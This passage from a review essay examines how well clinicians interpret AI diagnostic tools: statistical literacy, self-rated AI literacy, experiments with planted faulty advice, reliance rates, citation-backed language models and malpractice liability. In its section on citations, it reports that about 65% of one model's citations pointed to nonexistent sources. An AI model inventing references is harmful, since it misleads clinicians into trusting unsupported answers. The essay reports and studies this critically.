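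A vendor can truthfully report that its image-reading software finds more cancers, or finds them earlier. Judging by these results, many doctors would take either claim as proof that patients benefit. But the scenarios gave no information about the harms of screening, so they can't show how doctors would weigh such a claim against false alarms and unnecessary treatment.

### Using a test well without the arithmetic

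One of Morgan's participants objected that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine". The objection has some merit. An earlier study that Morgan and colleagues cite found that practitioners usually begin by recognising a pattern, and that only 10% go on to reason with probabilities. Doctors who misjudge a probability on a questionnaire may still make the right decision in the clinic, because they can learn to refer patients with a certain result to a cardiologist without calculating the chance of disease.

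The pneumonia case supports the objection. After a negative chest X-ray, 72.5% of practitioners would still have prescribed antibiotics to a feverish patient with a cough and worsening breathlessness. Their median estimate of the likelihood of infection, 50%, was much too high, but Morgan and colleagues accept that antibiotics are often appropriate when it is only moderate.

The responses to the urine case are harder to defend. The patient was a man who had noticed that his urine smelled foul but had no pain or difficulty urinating. After a positive culture, 71% of practitioners would have given him antibiotics, although the evidence put his chance of an infection at 8.3% or less. For the woman with the positive stress test, 78% would have treated cardiac ischaemia, although her chance of having it was at most 11%. In both cases practitioners overestimated the chance of disease and most chose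 a doubtful treatment, though the survey can't prove that the overestimates caused these choices.

The objection is also weaker for algorithms than for familiar tests. Doctors can act sensibly on a mammogram without knowing its positive predictive value because there are already guidelines, specialists and follow-up tests for dealing with a positive result. A newly installed risk score may have no established response. Purchasing committees can't rely on pattern recognition at all, because they have to compare published figures before anyone in the hospital has used the product.

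Other features of these studies could make clinicians look worse than they are. Morgan's respondents had no reference works or calculators. They had to state a starting probability, which they may never do in practice. Their test results were simply positive or negative, whereas a real mammogram report describes how suspicious a finding looks. Many worked in academic centres, where patients tend to be sicker, so their high estimates may partly reflect the patients they usually see.

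Self-selection is a smaller problem here than in most surveys. Morgan and colleagues recruited through the leaders of practices and residency programmes, so the practices were not a random sample. However, 76.5% of the practitioners they invited completed every question. Even if all the others had answered Manrai's question correctly, more than a third of those invited would still have put the probability at 95% or higher. Wegwarth and colleagues had a 79% cooperation rate, though among physicians who had already agreed to take part in online research.

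### Tests of knowledge about AI

Studies of what clinicians know about AI usually ask them to rate their own knowledge rather than testing it. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found 76 studies that assessed participants' knowledge of AI. In 66 of them, participants rated themselves. The other ten counted correct responses to statements about how AI is defined and used. A doctor could do well on such a test without knowing what an AUC of 0.91 means.

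*AI and algorithmic literacy among health workers* (Iyamu, Wheelans and colleagues, 2026) found 12 eligible studies published between January 2020 and May 2025. Ten concerned people still in training, mainly medical students, and most of the measurement relied on self-rating. In one exception, trainee general practitioners in China read simulated answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024, to examination-style clinical questions and marked each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The trainees struggled to identify the errors. This test is closer than self-rating to the judgment a clinician has to make about a single output, although the trainees had no patient to ask for missing information.

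Tests like that one measure medical knowledge as much as knowledge of AI. *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful* studied students appraising answers from language models. Only 56% of the 148 participants knew enough about the medical topic to be ready for the task. They took part about eight weeks before their examinations and might have done better after revising, but a course on how language models work would not have taught them the medical topic.

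None of this directly shows whether clinicians can interpret an AUC, a calibration slope or an external validation study. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou writes that the skills needed to interpret external validation statistics, or to check whether performance differs between groups of patients, are "seldom required and tested". This is a judgment from a narrative review, not a count of tests, but the ten objective assessments in the meta-analysis are consistent with it. For now, the results on positive predictive value are the best guide. Clinicians who struggle with that figure probably find calibration no easier, but this is an inference, and a short explanation might help more with one than with the other.

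*A Chinese Expert Consensus on the Artificial Intelligence Proficiency of Medical Students* recommends testing students with a bank of at least 50 questions and with simulated cases in which, for example, an AI misdiagnosis leads to a dispute with a patient. The proposed scoring for the cases gives 50 points for communication with the patient, 30 for ethical judgment and 20 for verifying data. A student could therefore score well on them despite being poor at noticing that the algorithm was wrong.

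### Self-rated AI literacy

In most surveys of AI literacy, respondents agree or disagree with a list of statements. *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* gives examples from a scale for medical students, such as "I can identify potential biases in the data used by the AI model", which students rated from 1 to 7. The scale had high internal consistency, meaning that students who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others. This shows that the items measure something in common, which could be general confidence about AI, but it does not show that any student can find a bias in a dataset.

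There is some evidence that such ratings are too high. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou describes validation studies in which respondents consistently overestimated their skills on eHEALS, an eight-item scale from 2006 on which people rate their ability to find and use health information online. These studies predate clinical language models and were not about evaluating algorithms, but they used the same method, self-rating.

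Recent surveys are therefore better evidence of how prepared respondents feel than of how prepared they are. In *AI Literacy Among Chinese Medical Students* (2026), students scored higher on knowledge of AI than on attitudes or behaviour, but the researchers warn that respondents may have given answers that made them look good, and they call for assessments based on performance. In *Artificial intelligence literacy and associated factors among gastroenterologists in China* (2026), practising specialists who had received AI training or used AI tools more often rated their literacy higher. Training may have taught them something, but it may equally have raised their confidence or attracted doctors who were already comfortable with the technology. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish these explanations.

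Many clinicians say they know little about AI. In the 2025 meta-analysis, 53 studies had respondents who could be divided into those with low and high knowledge, mostly based on self-ratings. About half of the respondents had low knowledge in 19 of these studies, and at least three-quarters had high knowledge in only six. If clinicians generally overrate their knowledge, they know even less than these results suggest.

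### What physicians want to know before adopting a tool

Interviews can show what physicians ask about an algorithm, but not whether they would understand the answers. For *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians at a university hospital in Liège, Belgium. The physicians were concerned with whether the tools were reliable, how they had been validated and whether the results were clinically relevant. One radiologist complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know". These concerns are sensible and close to those that performance information should address. But the researchers also noticed that some physicians who were broadly familiar with AI had only narrow technical knowledge.

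Hennrich, Doctor and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Physicians to Make an Informed Adoption Decision on Artificial Intelligence Applications*, studied the decision to adopt AI in medical imaging. They reviewed 19 articles, then interviewed 14 experts in Europe and Australia in 2024, and identified 11 measures. Nine are meant to inform the decision, including education, practical training, transparency, evidence of medical and business value, and central expert panels. The other two, a marketplace for AI applications and implementation guidelines, support physicians who have decided to adopt AI.

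Only five of the 14 interviewees were radiologists. The others researched or developed AI, so the list reflects their beliefs about physicians' needs at least as much as it reflects what physicians say they need. When interviewees ran out of ideas, the interviewers also asked them to assess measures from the literature or earlier interviews, so agreement among them is less informative than if each had raised the same point independently.

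The study also treats wider adoption as the desired outcome, although an informed physician will sometimes decide not to adopt. Its suggestions for educating physicians include targeted marketing campaigns to increase their trust in AI. Such a campaign could succeed without helping anyone recognise a poor product. The study also recommends teaching radiologists the terminology, possibilities and challenges of AI, which is closer to what they need to evaluate products. The expert panels would do part of this evaluation for individual physicians, much as a hospital committee does.

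### What training changes

Medical schools teach diagnostic statistics only briefly, and Morgan and colleagues note that schools often check what students have learned only by asking them to assess themselves. AHRQ says that training in probabilistic reasoning as part of clinical work is lacking. Manrai and colleagues would have future doctors study statistics instead of calculus before medical school.

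The best-supported improvement is to present test results as natural frequencies, which are counts of people, instead of percentages. In 1995 Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed that people reason better about test results in this form. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* illustrates this with a mammogram that has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 9%, in a population where 1% of women have breast cancer. Working out from these percentages how many positive results are correct requires a formula, but it is easier with counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer. Nine of them test positive, as do about 89 of the 990 who do not have cancer, so nine of 98 positive results are correct, or about 9%.

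Some of the failure that Manrai and others measured therefore comes from how the information was presented, which a developer or hospital could correct without retraining anyone. But natural frequencies only make the calculation easier. Someone still has to supply the figure of 10 in 1,000, and Morgan's practitioners went wrong mainly in supplying such figures.

Brief written explanations have had less encouraging results. After the physicians in Wegwarth's study had judged the test with the impressive survival figures, they read a note explaining that better survival does not prove that screening saves lives. Although 76% called the note helpful, 29% said it made them more likely to recommend the test, and only 21% said it made them less likely. Clinicians' ratings of how useful an explanation is are evidently a poor measure of whether they understood it. A second note, on the test that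 reduced mortality, warned that preventing one death might mean up to 47 unnecessary diagnoses. It worked better, making 40% less likely to recommend the test, but it still made 23% more likely to do so.

Most research on AI training has not yet measured such effects. Of the 12 studies that Iyamu and colleagues reviewed, only two examined educational interventions with generative AI, and the survey of Chinese gastroenterologists concludes with a call for trials that test competence objectively. Better knowledge might also fail to change what clinicians do when they see a confident recommendation on the screen. One trial has examined this possibility by giving wrong advice to physicians trained in AI.

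## Experiments in which clinicians receive faulty advice

That trial follows a design that researchers have also used with X-rays, mammograms and heart tracings. Clinicians diagnose a set of cases for which the researchers know the right answer. They see advice on each case, and the researchers have usually made some of it wrong on purpose. The researchers then measure how often the clinicians are right when the advice is right, when it is wrong and, in some experiments, when there is no advice.

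Measuring the harm from faulty advice requires knowing how well doctors do without advice. If doctors are right in 80% of cases with good advice, 50% with bad advice and 65% with none, half of the 30-point gap between good and bad advice is harm from the bad advice, and the other half is help from the good advice. Some of the best-known experiments include no unaided readings, so they can't separate the two.

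A clinician who makes a wrong diagnosis after receiving wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. The error is automation bias only if the clinician followed the machine's advice despite good reason to reject it. Some researchers therefore have clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the advice, and then let them revise it.

### Two reliance rates

With a diagnosis recorded before and after the advice, researchers can calculate two rates:

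- The adoption rate covers cases in which the clinician was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of these cases in which the clinician switched to the advice.
- The resistance rate covers cases in which the clinician was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the clinician kept the original answer.

A low adoption rate indicates under-reliance, and a low resistance rate indicates over-reliance. Ideally both would be 100%.

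Each rate means little on its own, because a clinician who always switches to the advised answer has an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%, and one who never switches has the reverse. The two rates add up to 100% for anyone who switches without regard to who is right. For example, someone who switches at random in 40% of disagreements has an adoption rate of 40% and a resistance rate of 60%. The amount by which the sum exceeds 100% therefore shows how well a clinician distinguishes good advice from bad when deciding whether to switch.

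Many researchers use a simpler definition of over-reliance, which counts every wrong recommendation that a user follows. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance on AI, found this definition in 10 (45%) of the studies it covered. The definition does not distinguish doctors who had no better answer of their own from doctors who gave up a correct one.

### X-rays, mammograms and experience

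In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight X-rays, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

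Radiologists did 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors did 38% better. On the two X-rays with wrong advice, 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors got both diagnoses wrong, while 28% of radiologists and 17% of the others got both right. Nobody read the X-rays without advice, so some of these doctors may have been wrong anyway. Wrong advice made an especially large difference on two X-rays where the disease was in a place readers often overlook, behind the heart or at the top of a lung.

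The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but they were no better at resisting it. They also rated incorrect advice lower than correct advice, which means many had some doubts about the incorrect advice but still got the diagnosis wrong.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) studied whether experience protects radiologists from faulty advice. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They were shown suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

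| Radiologists | Correct grades with correct suggestions | Correct grades with wrong suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists with different levels of experience performed almost equally well when the software's suggestions were correct. The more experienced did better when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced were then wrong more often than right. A hospital therefore could not learn which radiologists work safely with the software by testing them only on cases it got right.

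*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) includes the unaided comparison that Gaube's experiment lacked. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With 30 readings in each group, the study is too small to rule out an effect on experts, and the experts in Dratsch's experiment were clearly affected. But both experiments suggest that the clinicians who could benefit most from an algorithm's help are also the least able to notice its errors.

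### Why explanations did not help

Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) tested whether clinicians are less likely to be misled by wrong advice when they are shown the reasons for it. They randomised clinicians who were diagnosing hospital patients from written case descriptions, and showed some of them predictions from deliberately biased models. A systematic bias ought to be a good test for explanations, because the model goes wrong for the same reason each time and an explanation might expose it. According to Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, the biased predictions made clinicians less accurate, and standard explanations did not prevent this. *AI Consilium* (2026) also reports that the explanations, which it describes as visual, did not remove the harm.

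One reason is that a visual explanation usually shows which part of the image influenced the model's output, but gives little indication of whether the model classified that part correctly. In the aneurysm study, one false alarm marked an infundibulum, a harmless widening where a small artery begins. A coloured patch over that spot would have correctly located a bulge, but the reader would still have had to know that this kind of bulge is not an aneurysm.

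Another reason is the effort of checking. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite experiments outside medicine in which people used quick rules of thumb to decide whether to trust the system instead of working through its explanations. In that research, explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking the answer less effort than accepting it blindly. An arrow pointing to a hairline fracture might do this, because a radiologist can look at the spot and see whether the bone is broken. A diffuse patch of colour over half a lung does not, because the radiologist has to read the whole lung again.

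Explanations can also make advice more persuasive, which helps only if the advice is right. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations increased physicians' agreement with diagnoses, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

Even when the advice is mostly good, explaining it may add little benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% when they worked alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when the researchers added a map of the image regions behind the prediction. The 0.8-point gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

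People still ask for explanations. Bjelogrlic and colleagues held workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with a panel of health professionals, other staff, patients and students, and 68% of the panel rated an explanation of the determining factors as essential. A later briefing of up to 20 minutes on what explanation methods can and cannot do hardly changed how much explanation the panel wanted.

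### Wrong advice from a language model

The experiments so far mostly concerned images, and few of the participants had reason to know much about AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 for which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues recruited physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

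The 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside their usual resources. The researchers randomly selected half of the physicians to receive recommendations with errors inserted for three of the six cases. Assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored each physician's reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

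Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

These averages understate the effect of a single error, because only half of the recommendations in the flawed group contained errors. If the three unaltered cases went equally well in both groups, the adjusted loss on the altered cases averaged about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. Gaube and colleagues had suggested that making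 consultation voluntary might reduce over-reliance, but it did not prevent the harm in this trial.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training do not fully protect physicians from a language model's errors. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 25. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show how the physicians given flawed advice would have done without any advice. The sample was small. The published results cover 44 people, although the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, records 50 enrolled.

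### Citations as evidence

Some clinical language models now display the guidelines or textbook passages behind an answer. In principle, this is a better explanation than a coloured patch, because a doctor can read the passage and check whether it supports the answer.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of this kind called CORA, which runs on a freely available model, Llama-4 Scout, and searches a library of dermatology texts before answering. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question they recorded their own answer, saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own. The researchers planted no errors, so any faulty advice came from CORA's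 own mistakes.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's advice. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They accepted 64.3% of CORA's useful corrections (the adoption rate) and kept 64.6% of the correct answers that it contradicted (the resistance rate). If they had switched answers at random, the two rates would have added up to about 100%. The sum was 129%, so they chose better than chance, but they still chose wrongly more than a third of the time in both situations.

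The published counts allow a fuller breakdown of the 736 decisions. Some of the cells below follow by subtraction.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 (110 switched to the right answer) | 44 |

Physicians abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. They also changed six other correct answers to wrong ones. CORA must have given the correct answer in those six cases, so deference to a faulty answer cannot explain these changes.

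The physicians' judgments of the citations tracked their decisions closely, but the passages did little to help them tell correct advice from wrong advice. When they thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer, they adopted correct advice in 93 of 121 cases (77%) and gave up their own correct answer for wrong advice in 15 of 23 (65%). When they thought that no passage did, they adopted correct advice in 17 of 50 cases (34%) and gave up their own correct answer in 2 of 25 (8%).

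The physicians had some reason to trust the citations. When most raters thought a passage supported the answer, CORA was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% on the other questions. Chanda and colleagues think a citation misleads when the passage is about the right disease or drug but doesn't contain the fact that settles the question, and a hurried reader assumes it does.

The 35% figure is the weakest part of this evidence because it rests on 23 decisions and has a confidence interval of 17% to 53%. The physicians also judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Those already inclined to agree with the answer may have read the passage generously, so that their agreement led them to judge the citation favourably rather than the reverse. To test this, researchers would have to attach good and bad citations to right and wrong answers at random. Some of the rise in accuracy may also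 come from seeing the questions a second time, since nobody answered them twice without CORA.

Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, examined whether physicians are more satisfied with answers that have better citations. They checked whether each cited source existed, whether its details were accurate, how highly its journal ranked, and whether its content matched the text and was relevant to the case. Five physicians at an Israeli hospital put questions from their own practice to GPT-4o, to o1 (an OpenAI model designed for reasoning) and to OpenEvidence, a product built for medicine. In a second stage, the physicians rated answers to new questions without knowing whether a model or a human researcher had written them. The models' answers received a median rating of 4 out of 5 in both stages. About 65% of o1's citations were to sources that did not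 exist, and none of OpenEvidence's were. The physicians were nevertheless no more satisfied with OpenEvidence. Across the models, satisfaction correlated only weakly and inconsistently with citation quality.

Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest automation bias as an explanation, but their data are not enough to support it. They did not measure whether the answers were clinically correct, and an answer can be right even if its references are invented. The hospital's ethics board did not allow the answers to guide care, so the physicians never had to act on them. With only five physicians, the study could also have missed a moderate relationship. Many evaluations of language models treat satisfaction scores as evidence that an algorithm is reliable, and the study does give a good reason not to. So does Gaube's study, in which radiologists had a low opinion of AI advice but were still misled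 by it.

### Clinicians who ignore good advice

Most of these researchers set out to study over-reliance, but Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) argue in *Calibrating Reliance* that under-reliance is the more common problem. They pooled six simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals interpreted knee MRIs, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy video or image. Participants always recorded their own diagnosis first. The simulated AI was 78% or 80% accurate in the simulations for which the paper reports its accuracy.

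When the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their diagnosis 28% of the time. The pooled results also include odds ratios for wrongly deferring to the AI and for wrongly rejecting its advice. Converted roughly into the rates used above, these imply that participants resisted wrong advice in about four-fifths of cases but adopted correct advice in only about a third. Chanda's physicians adopted correct advice about twice as often. The conversion is rough partly because the paper's text and table give slightly different pooled values, but both sets lead to the same conclusion.

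Accuracy still improved, by 3.5 percentage points according to the paper's results and 2 according to its abstract. It improved even in the two simulations where the AI was less accurate than the average participant. This is possible because a less accurate AI can still be right about cases that a more accurate participant gets wrong.

Cabitza and colleagues also propose a single score for appropriate reliance, which came to 0.28. The score divides by all cases, including those in which the clinician and the AI agreed from the start. If both were right, the case counts as a success only if the clinician then became more confident, so a doctor who was correct and already certain lowers the score by staying certain. The 0.28 therefore can't be compared with Chanda's 64% or with chance. Bjelogrlic and colleagues misread it when they describe appropriate reliance in these experiments as "well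 below chance".

There is reason to take under-reliance seriously even without that score. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did well on the same cases in an exploratory analysis. The physicians with access to it presumably left many of its good answers unused.

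Chanda's results show the same thing. The two reliance rates were almost equal, but physicians left 61 of their own mistakes uncorrected when CORA was right and gave up only 17 correct answers when it was wrong. Under-reliance accounted for more than three times as many errors because CORA was right far more often than it was wrong. Chanda and colleagues nevertheless call abandoning a correct answer the more dangerous error. They have a point, because the software has then caused a mistake that would not otherwise have happened, and a hospital may reasonably feel more responsible for it. But for the patient, a wrong diagnosis is equally wrong however the doctor reached it. None of these experiments measured how serious the errors were, so they can't show which kind does more harm.

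Whether doctors answered before seeing the advice probably partly explains why Cabitza's participants held on to their own answers while Gaube's and Dratsch's gave in so easily. Doctors who have committed to a diagnosis have something to defend. When the advice arrives with the image, as it did in Gaube's experiment, it may direct their attention before they have formed a view and lead them to look for signs that confirm it. But order can't be the whole explanation, because Chanda's physicians also answered first and switched much more readily. They saw supporting passages, and the questions tested knowledge that a text can supply, while a radiologist who disagrees with a label on a scan has only the scan to consult.

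In Bjelogrlic and colleagues' summary of the wider research, novices tend to over-rely on advice because they are worse at detecting errors, whereas experts may under-rely on it. Results varied widely across Cabitza's own simulations. Twelve radiologists reading knee MRIs changed their diagnosis in only 13% of disagreements, while seven orthopaedic specialists of varying expertise reading spinal X-rays did so in 44%. The spinal X-ray simulation was the only one in which under-reliance did not appear.

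### Whether the experiments exaggerate

The experimenters usually decided how often the advice was wrong, and they chose high rates because rare errors would have required far more cases.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Origin of the errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qazi and colleagues, flawed group | 50% | Planted |
| Dratsch and colleagues, last 40 mammograms | 30% | Planted |
| Gaube and colleagues | 25% | Planted |
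| Cabitza and colleagues, where stated | 20–22% | Simulated |
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | The model's own |

The error rate can determine whether an algorithm appears to help. In Chanda's study, physicians gained 110 correct answers by following good advice and lost 17 by following bad advice. If CORA had been wrong half the time, as the recommendations were in Qazi's flawed group, and the physicians had behaved in the same way, they would have gained about 63 correct answers and lost about 68, and would have appeared to suffer from automation bias.

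*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial at the other extreme, with a more accurate algorithm. Pathologists read lung tissue samples with and without an AI model, which was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). The researchers found 12 readings in which a pathologist adopted a wrong prediction and did worse as a result. That is 0.2% of the assisted readings, but one for every ten wrong predictions. A hospital should care about the 0.2% when it decides whether to use the model, but a regulator who counts on pathologists to catch the model's errors should care more about the one in ten.

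Planted error rates therefore exaggerate the overall harm from over-reliance. But if clinicians become less watchful when errors are rare, as AHRQ warns, these rates may well understate how likely a doctor is to miss any particular error. Dratsch and colleagues partly allowed for this by making the first 10 suggestions correct, and they found some of the largest effects in this research.

Planted errors also differ from real ones in the cases they affect. An experimenter can attach a wrong recommendation to an easy case that a competent doctor would solve alone, whereas an algorithm's own mistakes tend to occur on cases that doctors also find hard. Chanda's physicians were initially right on 73% of the decisions where CORA was right, but on only 52% of those where it was wrong. A safeguard that relies on doctors to catch the software's errors is therefore weakest on the cases where those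 errors are most likely. Neither reliance rate reflects this, because both leave out the cases in which the doctor and the software were wrong together.

Using written cases and stored images could bias the results in either direction. Participants had no patient to examine or question. Doctors are often best able to correct an algorithm when they have information that it never received, such as the unusual drug taken by the man with the high prostate score. These experiments mostly gave the doctor and the software the same information, so they tested whether doctors interpret it better and left out the advantage that the legal arguments for relying on clinicians emphasise. But a written case also presents the relevant facts in a few paragraphs. On a ward they may be scattered through a long record, and a wrong recommendation may be harder to check.

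It is also unclear how much it matters that nobody's health was at stake. Gaube and colleagues concede that a web-based tool captures the risk in a decision poorly, and participants with nothing to lose may have clicked through without much thought. But Qazi's physicians had more than 12 minutes for each case and no ward to run, which is more time than many doctors get, while Chanda's had under two minutes per question. The low stakes could also exaggerate under-reliance, because a doctor can stick to a wrong answer out of pride without consequences. Nobody has yet run the same cases with and without real stakes, so we can only guess at the size of the distortion. I would put more weight on the direction of the findings than on any single percentage.

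### Judging the tool

These experiments mostly tested whether clinicians could reject single wrong outputs, which is a different task from judging whether a tool is any good. Chanda's physicians never learned whether a recommendation had been correct, so they could not work out CORA's accuracy during the experiment. Gaube's participants saw only eight cases. Even with full feedback, they could not have told from two errors in eight whether the tool was excellent or poor.

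Spotting a tool's individual errors and judging its overall accuracy are separate tasks, and a doctor can be good at one and bad at the other. In 219 decisions in Chanda's study, either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of them and the physician in 48. Deciding case by case, the physicians ended up with 141 correct answers. Always deferring to CORA would have given them 171. That policy requires no ability to spot errors, and it would have preserved all of CORA's mistakes. But it does require knowing that CORA is more accurate than oneself on this kind of question, which the physicians had no way to find out. If the tool had been right in only 48 of the 219 decisions, the same policy would have given them only 48 correct answers.

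Beliefs about the tool also affect how people treat individual outputs. Dratsch's radiologists saw 10 correct suggestions before the errors began, which gave them good reason to trust the tool, but the error rate then rose to 30%. The same sequence could occur by accident in a hospital if an algorithm worked well for its first few months and dataset shift then made it less accurate. Radiologists who had learned to trust it would have difficulty noticing the decline.

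Under-reliance may also be reasonable. A radiologist who overrules an unfamiliar program in most disagreements may be stubborn or sensibly cautious about a product with no known record. Either way, the reliance rates count the decision as a failure if the program turns out to be right. Information about the tool or a warning about the case might change such decisions. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), AI-trained physicians who received both scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone.

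Even a clinician who could do both tasks well would need time for them. The participants in these experiments had agreed to examine every case and had a researcher waiting for their answers. On an ordinary shift, a doctor who accepts a recommendation without checking it usually finishes sooner, and may never find out if the recommendation was wrong.

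## Evidence on incentives: liability, payment, reputation and time

Doctors may accept an algorithm's recommendation without checking it to save time. The risk of being sued by patients, possible payments from vendors for using their software, and colleagues' opinions of doctors who consult AI may each also influence whether a doctor checks the advice, or accepts or rejects it unchecked.

### The legal advantage of standard care

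Under US malpractice law, an injured patient generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a competent doctor in the same specialty, and that this caused the injury. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what this means for a doctor advised by an algorithm. In their example, the algorithm recommends a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. There are eight cases, depending on whether the recommended dose is standard, whether it is right for her, and whether the doctor follows the advice or gives a different dose.

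| The algorithm's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard dose, right for her | No injury, no liability | Injury, liable |
| Standard dose, wrong for her | Injury, not liable | No injury, no liability |
| Nonstandard dose, right for her | No injury, no liability | Injury, not liable |
| Nonstandard dose, wrong for her | Injury, liable | No injury, no liability |

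In the four cases with an injury, a doctor is liable only for giving a nonstandard dose, whatever the algorithm recommended. Price and colleagues therefore concluded, in a passage quoted in Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, that from a liability standpoint AI is safest as a confirmatory tool. They also noted that patients then lose the benefit whenever the algorithm has found something better than usual care.

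On this analysis, the doctor has no legal reason to find out how accurate the algorithm is. It's enough to compare the recommended dose with the usual one and accept the advice only if they match.

Price and colleagues had almost no court decisions on medical AI to work from, and they expected the standard of care to shift as more doctors used AI. Gerke still gave the same advice "for now" in an interview with Medical Economics (2025). The analysis also fits treatment better than diagnosis, because drugs have standard doses but there is no standard answer to whether a particular scan shows bleeding. A court has to ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed, and a patient's lawyer can point out that the software detected it.

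### Mock jurors and unusual treatment

Juries decide some US malpractice cases, and the verdicts lawyers expect from juries affect settlements in the rest. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave the chemotherapy story to a representative sample of US adults in March 2020. The standard dose was 900 mg every three weeks and the nonstandard dose was 4,500 mg. Each participant read one of four versions, all ending in harm to the patient, and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies less liability.

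*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with US adults, German adults and German physicians. It included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Dose given | Algorithm's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
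| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The 2026 paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

If jurors applied the law as Price and colleagues describe it, the two rows for the standard dose would have equal ratings. In 2020 they were 1.22 points apart. Both doctors gave the same dose and both patients were harmed, but participants judged the doctor who had overruled the algorithm more harshly. Rejecting nonstandard advice did not protect the doctor. Participants in 2020 rated rejecting it slightly worse than following it, and in the three later samples the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

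The experiments support half of the legal theory. Doctors seem safer from liability when they accept advice to give standard care. But when the advice is to give unusual care, jurors don't clearly favour accepting or rejecting it, so doctors are freer than the theory implies to do what seems best for the patient.

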